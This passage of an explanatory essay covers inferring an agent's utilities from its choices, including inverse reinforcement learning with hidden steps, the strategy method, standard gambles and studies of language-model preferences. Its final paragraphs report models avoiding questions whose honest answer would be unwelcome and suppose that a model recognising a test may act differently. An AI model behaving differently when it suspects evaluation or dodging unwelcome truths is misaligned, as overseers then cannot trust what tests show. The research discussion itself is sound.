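| Situation | Rewards assumed | New engines replaced | Worn engines replaced |
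|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Either set | 10% | 50% |
| Subsidy | Either set | 7% | 65% |
| Better engines | Replacing always has reward 0 | 7% | 64% |
| Better engines | Replacing a worn engine has reward −2 | 4% | 78% |

The observers agree about the subsidy but disagree about the better engines. Compared with the first observer's utility function, the second's subtracts 2 whenever the company has a worn engine and adds 1.8 a month earlier, whenever the company does something that leads to one. Since 1.8 is the discounted value of 2, these amounts cancel out and the company's choices don't change. They still cancel with a subsidy. But with better engines, keeping a new engine would add 1.8 every time and lead to the subtraction of 2 only half the time. The amounts would no longer cancel, so the difference between the utility functions would affect what the company does, which is why the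 observers disagree.

The choice of anchor generally doesn't affect predictions about adding a known amount to a reward, but it can affect predictions about new transition probabilities. For the latter, the observer needs evidence for the anchor's value, such as the actual price of an engine. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) lists several econometric studies of which predictions about changed circumstances can be determined from the data, including Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021). *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) uses an earlier model by the same three economists, of a firm entering and leaving a market, and examines the researcher's assumption about the distribution of the random part of behaviour. The chosen distribution affects both the estimated utilities and the predictions from them.

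The observer of the example tree can make the same kind of check for a new choice between two options by calculating the difference in expected utility for every feasible *x*. If one option is never worse, they can predict the choice without knowing *x*, except when the options tie. When inequalities describe a convex feasible set, two linear programs are enough to find the smallest and largest difference. If the set has several pieces, the observer checks each one.

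Suppose the agent picked *b*, so *x* is between 1/4 and 3/4. The agent would then choose M over a 20% chance of the best outcome, and would choose an 80% chance of the best outcome over M. The observer can't predict which it would choose if the chance were 50%.

If the agent picked *a* and lost early, its *x* may be anywhere in the lowest or highest quarter, so the observer can't safely make either of the first two predictions. But the observer can predict that the agent would pick *a* again if the chance of reaching N rose from 50% to 60%, since this makes *a* better and leaves *b* unchanged. If the chance fell to 40%, only agents with *x* up to 0.05 would still pick *a*.

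Lazzati and Metelli prove that their risk model has the same limits. Two utility functions can both fit an agent's behaviour perfectly but share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original problem, a policy that is almost optimal under one function can be much worse under the other. An adviser who imitates the agent imperfectly might therefore lose very little or a great deal. Demonstrations in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

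### Steps the observer did not see

Robots often watch other agents that pass behind walls or out of camera range, which researchers call occlusion. The robot then misses steps the agent took, which is different from the agent leaving branches unvisited.

Bogert and Doshi (2014) studied a robot that must infer the goals of patrolling robots to plan a route around them. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), they used only the states the observer could see. They searched for rewards whose policy would match the patrollers' average behaviour in those states, without trying to reconstruct what happened elsewhere.

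Bogert and colleagues (2016) instead treated the missing steps as hidden variables. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as an improvement because the observer averages over the possible missing steps, given the steps they saw. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot working beside a person who picks fruit. The person grips ripe and unripe fruit with different force, which the robot can't see.

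*A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) calls this method HiddenDataEM. The method uses the current estimate of the rewards to calculate how likely each possible version of the missing steps is, then finds new rewards that fit the average of those versions, weighted by their probability. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing, although the result may be only a local optimum.

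A simplified version works in the example tree. Suppose an agent always picks *a* and, at N, takes M with unknown probability *m* and otherwise flips the coin. The observer sees only how each run ends. Out of 100 runs, 30 end with M, 10 with the best outcome and 60 with the worst. Some of those 60 runs ended before the agent reached N, and the rest ended when it lost the coin flip there.

If the observer starts by guessing *m* = 0.5, a fifth of the runs with the worst outcome, or 12 runs, should have included a lost coin flip. Together with the 10 successful flips, this means the agent took M in 30 of about 52 visits to N, so the new estimate of *m* is 0.58. With this estimate, there should have been about 10.5 lost flips, and *m* becomes 0.59. The estimate settles at 0.6, with 10 lost flips. Counting only the runs in which the final outcome reveals the choice at N would give 30 out of 40,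 or 0.75, which is too high because it leaves out every lost flip.

If the agent's choices at N follow the logistic model with coefficient 16, a probability of 0.6 implies that *x* is about 0.525, so the observer has learned something about the agent's values without seeing its choices at N.

The same procedure fails if the agent never reached N. Suppose the observer knows that all 100 runs ended in an early loss. Starting from *m* = 0.5, they would fill in M for half of the missing choices and the coin flip for the other half, so the new estimate would again be 0.5. Starting from 0.9, they would get 0.9 again. An early loss has probability 1/2 whatever the agent would have done at N, so these runs cannot correct the first guess.

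The agent's choice of *a* at the root provides some evidence, but averaging over the two possible choices at N would misrepresent it. A rational agent picks *a* because of the better option at N, not because of an average of the two. With an even average, no *x* would explain the choice, just as none would if the agent expected to choose at random at N.

Hidden steps are informative only if they affect something the observer sees. If the observer saw neither the choice at N nor the final outcome, the procedure would again return its starting value of *m*, even if the agent had reached N many times.

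## Can the observer find out what the agent would have done?

An agent that picks *b* never reaches N, and one that picks *a* reaches it only half the time. But instead of only watching, some observers can ask the agent for its plan, change the tree, or offer new choices that involve M. If the agent is a computer program, they may be able to start it at N.

### Asking for the whole plan

Experimental economists often need to know how people would respond to a move that others rarely make. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which the first player could take 550 points for each player or pass the decision on. The second player could then choose 400 points each, or 750 for the first player and 375 for themselves. Only 5 of 66 first players passed the decision on. The experimenters still had 66 answers, because they had asked every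 second player in advance what they would choose.

This is called the strategy method. Reinhard Selten introduced a more elaborate version in 1967, in which participants first played the game to learn it, then wrote out complete strategies and revised them after discussion. Today, participants usually state a choice for each node they might reach, and the experimenter carries out whichever one applies.

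In the example tree, the observer would ask the agent what to do at N and promise to carry out the answer. An expected utility maximiser that picks *a* has a reason to answer truthfully, because a false answer could only make *a* worse. If it says M, the observer learns that *x* is at least 3/4, even if the run then ends in an early loss. But an agent that intends to pick *b* loses nothing by answering carelessly. The observer can give that agent a reason to answer truthfully too, by announcing that they will pick *a* on its behalf in one run out of twenty.

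Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons between what people say they would do and what people do when they face the choice. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine had mixed results.

Most of these experiments were games between several people, but two are closer to the example tree because each participant faced only chance. In one, 63 people said whether they would buy insurance at each of seven possible levels of wealth. After learning their actual wealth, only two changed their minds. In the other, 31 people wrote a strategy for when to stop collecting bids on an item, and their own decisions matched the strategy 92% of the time. These figures may overstate how well stated plans predict choices, since people who have just stated a plan may stick to it because they dislike changing their minds.

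The gap between what people choose in advance and what they do in live play is clearest for punishment. In one experiment, players could pay to punish a partner who had misled them and then made a choice that hurt them. When choosing in advance, 28% chose to punish, but 56% did so when the situation arose. In another experiment, the figures were 0% and 42%. People punished more in live play in all five studies that Brandts and Charness could compare, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times. Perhaps people don't foresee how angry they will be, although the survey found no clear difference between emotional and unemotional games in general.

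All four studies that found a clear difference asked for at most two conditional choices, as the observer of the example tree would. In a market-entry game, stated plans and live play led to nearly the same number of entries, but individuals behaved differently under the two methods. An observer inferring one agent's utilities therefore can't rely on errors cancelling out across a group.

A stated plan can nevertheless be better evidence of utilities than a live choice. The naive pessimist from earlier, with *x* = 0.2, plans to flip the coin but then takes M at N, which misleads the observer. The observer would correctly conclude from the stated plan that *x* is at most 1/4, but would mispredict what the agent does at N.

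### Changing the tree

The observer may also be able to alter the tree and watch the agent choose again. Suppose the agent has picked *a* and lost early, so *x* is in the lowest or highest quarter of the range. If the observer changes the chance node so that it always leads to N, option *a* is worth at least 1/2 and *b* at most 7/16, so every agent picks *a* and the observer sees what it chooses at N.

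The observer can distinguish the two explanations from the agent's choice at the root, even if the agent never reaches N. Suppose the observer replaces *b* with a lottery that gives M with probability 0.6 and the worst outcome otherwise. An agent in the lowest quarter still picks *a*, which is worth 0.25 to it, because the lottery is worth at most 0.15. An agent in the highest quarter switches to the lottery, because 0.6*x* is more than 0.5*x*.

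A lottery between only the best and worst outcomes would also work if the best had probability 0.3. An agent with *x* in the lowest quarter would switch to it, while one with *x* in the highest quarter would keep *a*, which is worth at least 0.375 to it. But the observer couldn't use such lotteries to narrow down *x* within the lowest quarter, because *a* is worth 1/4 for every *x* below 1/2. An agent with *x* = 0 and one with *x* = 0.2 would therefore agree on the value of each option at the root.

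Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can choose the transition probabilities and watch the same agent in a series of environments. In their basic setting, the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. They proved that an observer who can set any transition probabilities can recover the reward function as fully as behaviour allows, and that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. If the observer has to choose environments from a fixed list, picking the most informative one at each step comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result.

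Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person gives a demonstration only when the machine's behaviour falls short of the best by more than a margin *ε*. If the machine can choose the tasks, it can learn the person's rewards to within *ε* from a number of demonstrations that grows with log(1/*ε*). If someone else chooses them, it may never learn all the rewards. If every task were the example tree, for instance, the machine would need to learn only which quarter *x* is in. But even if an adversary chooses the tasks, the machine falls short by more than *ε* at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*) times, where *d* is the number of features that determine the reward.

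Lazzati and Metelli also found that observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity, but no collection of environments can reveal the zero point or unit of the utility scale, or distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser with the opposite utilities. The observer must also make sure that the agent knows about each change, because an agent that still believes *a* leads to N half the time will choose as it did before.

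### Asking about M directly

The observer can also ask questions that don't depend on the tree. In Benabbou and Perny's method, the agent chooses between M and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability λ and the worst otherwise. The observer sets λ to the middle of the remaining range, so each answer halves the range.

Starting from the whole range, 0 to 1, ten answers reduce its width to 1/1024. An observer who has seen the agent pick *a* and lose early needs only nine. The first question, with λ = 1/2, is the choice at N, and either answer leaves a single quarter. Suppose the agent's true *x* is 0.9:

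| Question | λ | Correct answer | Remaining range | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | M | 3/4 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 7/8 | M | 7/8 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 15/16 | Lottery | 7/8 to 15/16 | 65% |
| 4 | 29/32 | Lottery | 7/8 to 29/32 | 52% |

The last column uses the logistic model with coefficient 16 and shows why the observer is unlikely to get near 1/1024 with a real person. The closer λ is to *x*, the less the agent cares which option it gets, and by the fourth question its answer is little better than a coin toss. Even if each answer had only a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right about 60% of the time.

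A single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true value. If the agent mistakenly takes the lottery at the second question, the range becomes 3/4 to 7/8. The agent will then tend to take M every time, and the estimate will rise towards 7/8. An observer who notices this run of identical answers can repeat the earlier question. They can also treat each answer as evidence that makes some values less likely without ruling them out.

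Doctors and health economists use questions of this kind, known as standard gambles, to measure how bad a medical condition is for someone. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a typical version, which offers a pill that cures the condition with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death. It reports that many people give inconsistent answers even after training, and that the results depend on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities.

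Asking people to describe what they want may not be easier than observing their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that make economic decisions for a person using either the person's written instructions or a record of their choices. It concludes that people find it hard to put their preferences into words, and that a small amount of choice data can be an effective alternative. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

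### Asking only what matters

An adviser needs to know *x* only precisely enough to tell which strategy is best for the agent. Chajewska and colleagues start from a prior over the agent's utilities and find the strategy with the highest expected utility under it. They then ask the question whose answer would improve the recommendation most on average, update the prior and repeat. They stop when the expected loss from following the current recommendation is small enough.

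In the example tree, an adviser with a uniform prior starts by recommending *b*. Asking only about λ = 1/2 halves the range but doesn't change the recommendation, whichever answer the agent gives. If the agent takes M, the average value of *x* becomes 3/4, where *b* is as good as *a* followed by M. If it takes the lottery, the average becomes 1/4, where *b* is as good as *a* followed by the coin flip.

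Asking about λ = 3/4 is better. A quarter of the time the agent takes M, and the adviser then switches to *a* with M, which gains 1/32 on average, so the question is worth 1/128. Chajewska and colleagues prove more generally that the most valuable λ is always one at which two strategies tie. The number of strategies that can be best for some value of a given utility is at most the number of nodes in the tree, so the adviser has few values of λ to check.

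If the adviser has already seen the agent pick *a* and lose early, the question at λ = 1/2 becomes worth 1/32, and its answer also settles the whole strategy. An adviser would stop there, while an observer interested in the agent's values might want to continue.

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on utility functions that other researchers had collected from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests, a decision with 108 possible outcomes. With a loose stopping rule, the method needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendation reduced her expected utility by 0.01 to 0.04, or by 0.28 in the worst case. A stricter rule needed 5.9 to 9 questions and cut the worst loss to 0.087. The questions were also fairly easy. On average, the first one used a probability 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent.

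Benabbou and Perny work backward through the tree without needing a prior. At each decision node, they calculate the most the agent could lose from the current recommendation under any utility function that is still possible. They ask questions until this worst-case loss is small enough, then keep one option at that node and move on.

Suppose the observer has not seen the agent choose and accepts a total loss of up to 0.1. Two decisions can occur on one path, so the limit at each node is 0.05. At N, either option could be worse than the other by 1/2, so the observer asks about λ = 1/2. If the agent takes M, the wrong choice at the root could still lose 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the limit, so the observer asks about λ = 3/4. These two questions settle the strategy, and the answers narrow *x* to one quarter of the range. The method guarantees that at most six questions are needed.

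In tests with simulated people, the method, which asks questions during its search, needed an average of 23 questions and 65 seconds for trees with about 10¹⁵⁴ strategies. On smaller trees, with a tolerance of 0.05, it took 22 questions and about a second, while finding every strategy that might be best before asking anything took 12 questions and 35 minutes. The slower method may be preferable if each question asks a patient to imagine a painless death.

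### Starting a program at N

If the agent is a program and its environment is under the observer's control, the observer can save the program's state just after it picks *a*. If the chance node then gives the worst outcome, the observer can restore the saved state and make the chance event turn out the other way. The program then reaches N with the history it would have had, and the observer sees what it would have done there. If the program's choices are partly random, the observer can repeat this many times.

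If the agent is a language model, the observer can describe a situation and ask it to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for random variation. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability

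Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, for example, the probability is 84%.

A single utility function described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, like the apple, banana and cherry. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The value larger models gave a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

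Another of their tests involves something close to a continuation value. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short scenarios in which two starting situations led to two endings with different probabilities. As models got larger, their utilities for the starting situations more closely matched what one would expect from the endings. This match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. But nobody makes a decision between the start and the end of these scenarios, so the test doesn't show whether a model would value N at max(*x*, 1/2).

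Some of the inferred values are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get this figure, they assumed that the utility of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, with separate constants for each country. The logarithm makes the exchange rate sensitive to errors. If two countries have the same *a*, an error of 0.7*a* in the difference between their *b* values doubles or halves the rate.

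### Does the wording create the preference?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will appear to have a preference even if it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they preferred both options equally or that it depended. When asked for their stated preferences, models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. Indifference would be easy to handle, since the inequalities in the example tree allow ties. "It depends" is a bigger problem because it may mean the description leaves out something that matters to the choice.

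The order of the options can also matter. If researchers ask each question in both orders, a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time. It will look indifferent, even though it may not have compared the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held when they made superficial changes to the questions, but other researchers have changed the method of asking. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Rozen and colleagues, who found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

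Studies of patience illustrate the disagreement. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts later, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire about delayed rewards, then searched more finely for the points at which their choices switched. It concludes that these models have no stable preference function of this kind. Both findings could be right about the models they cover, but Mazeika and colleagues' result can't show that consistent curves are common, because their main analysis left out models without them.

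### Do models act on the choices they state?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many options, but a large share of answers still didn't match the utility function, and the choices were hypothetical.

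Gu, Wang and Han's *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated principles with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found substantial differences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these scenarios were hypothetical too, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley doesn't actually control one.

Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model had to answer one question from each of 900 pairs. Nearly all the models preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they produce when free to write anything, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories usually corresponded to a 97% chance of choosing the favourite. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer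 cycles, even after the researchers corrected for large position biases in several models.

So the link between capability and coherence doesn't depend on purely hypothetical choices. But the experiment doesn't show that a model would pursue its favourite tasks without being offered a choice. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried using models' preferences as incentives to make them work harder and found no reliable effect. They also cite Yamin and colleagues (2026), who tested revealed preferences directly and found only moderate coherence.

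A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is in a test. If the model has picked *a*, the observer can reduce this risk by replaying an ordinary run and changing only the chance event. If the model always picks *b*, it never reaches N on its own, so the observer has to invent a history in which it picked *a*. A capable model might notice that it would not have made that choice. Its behaviour at N would then show what it does when it suspects a test, which may differ from what it would do if it reached N itself.
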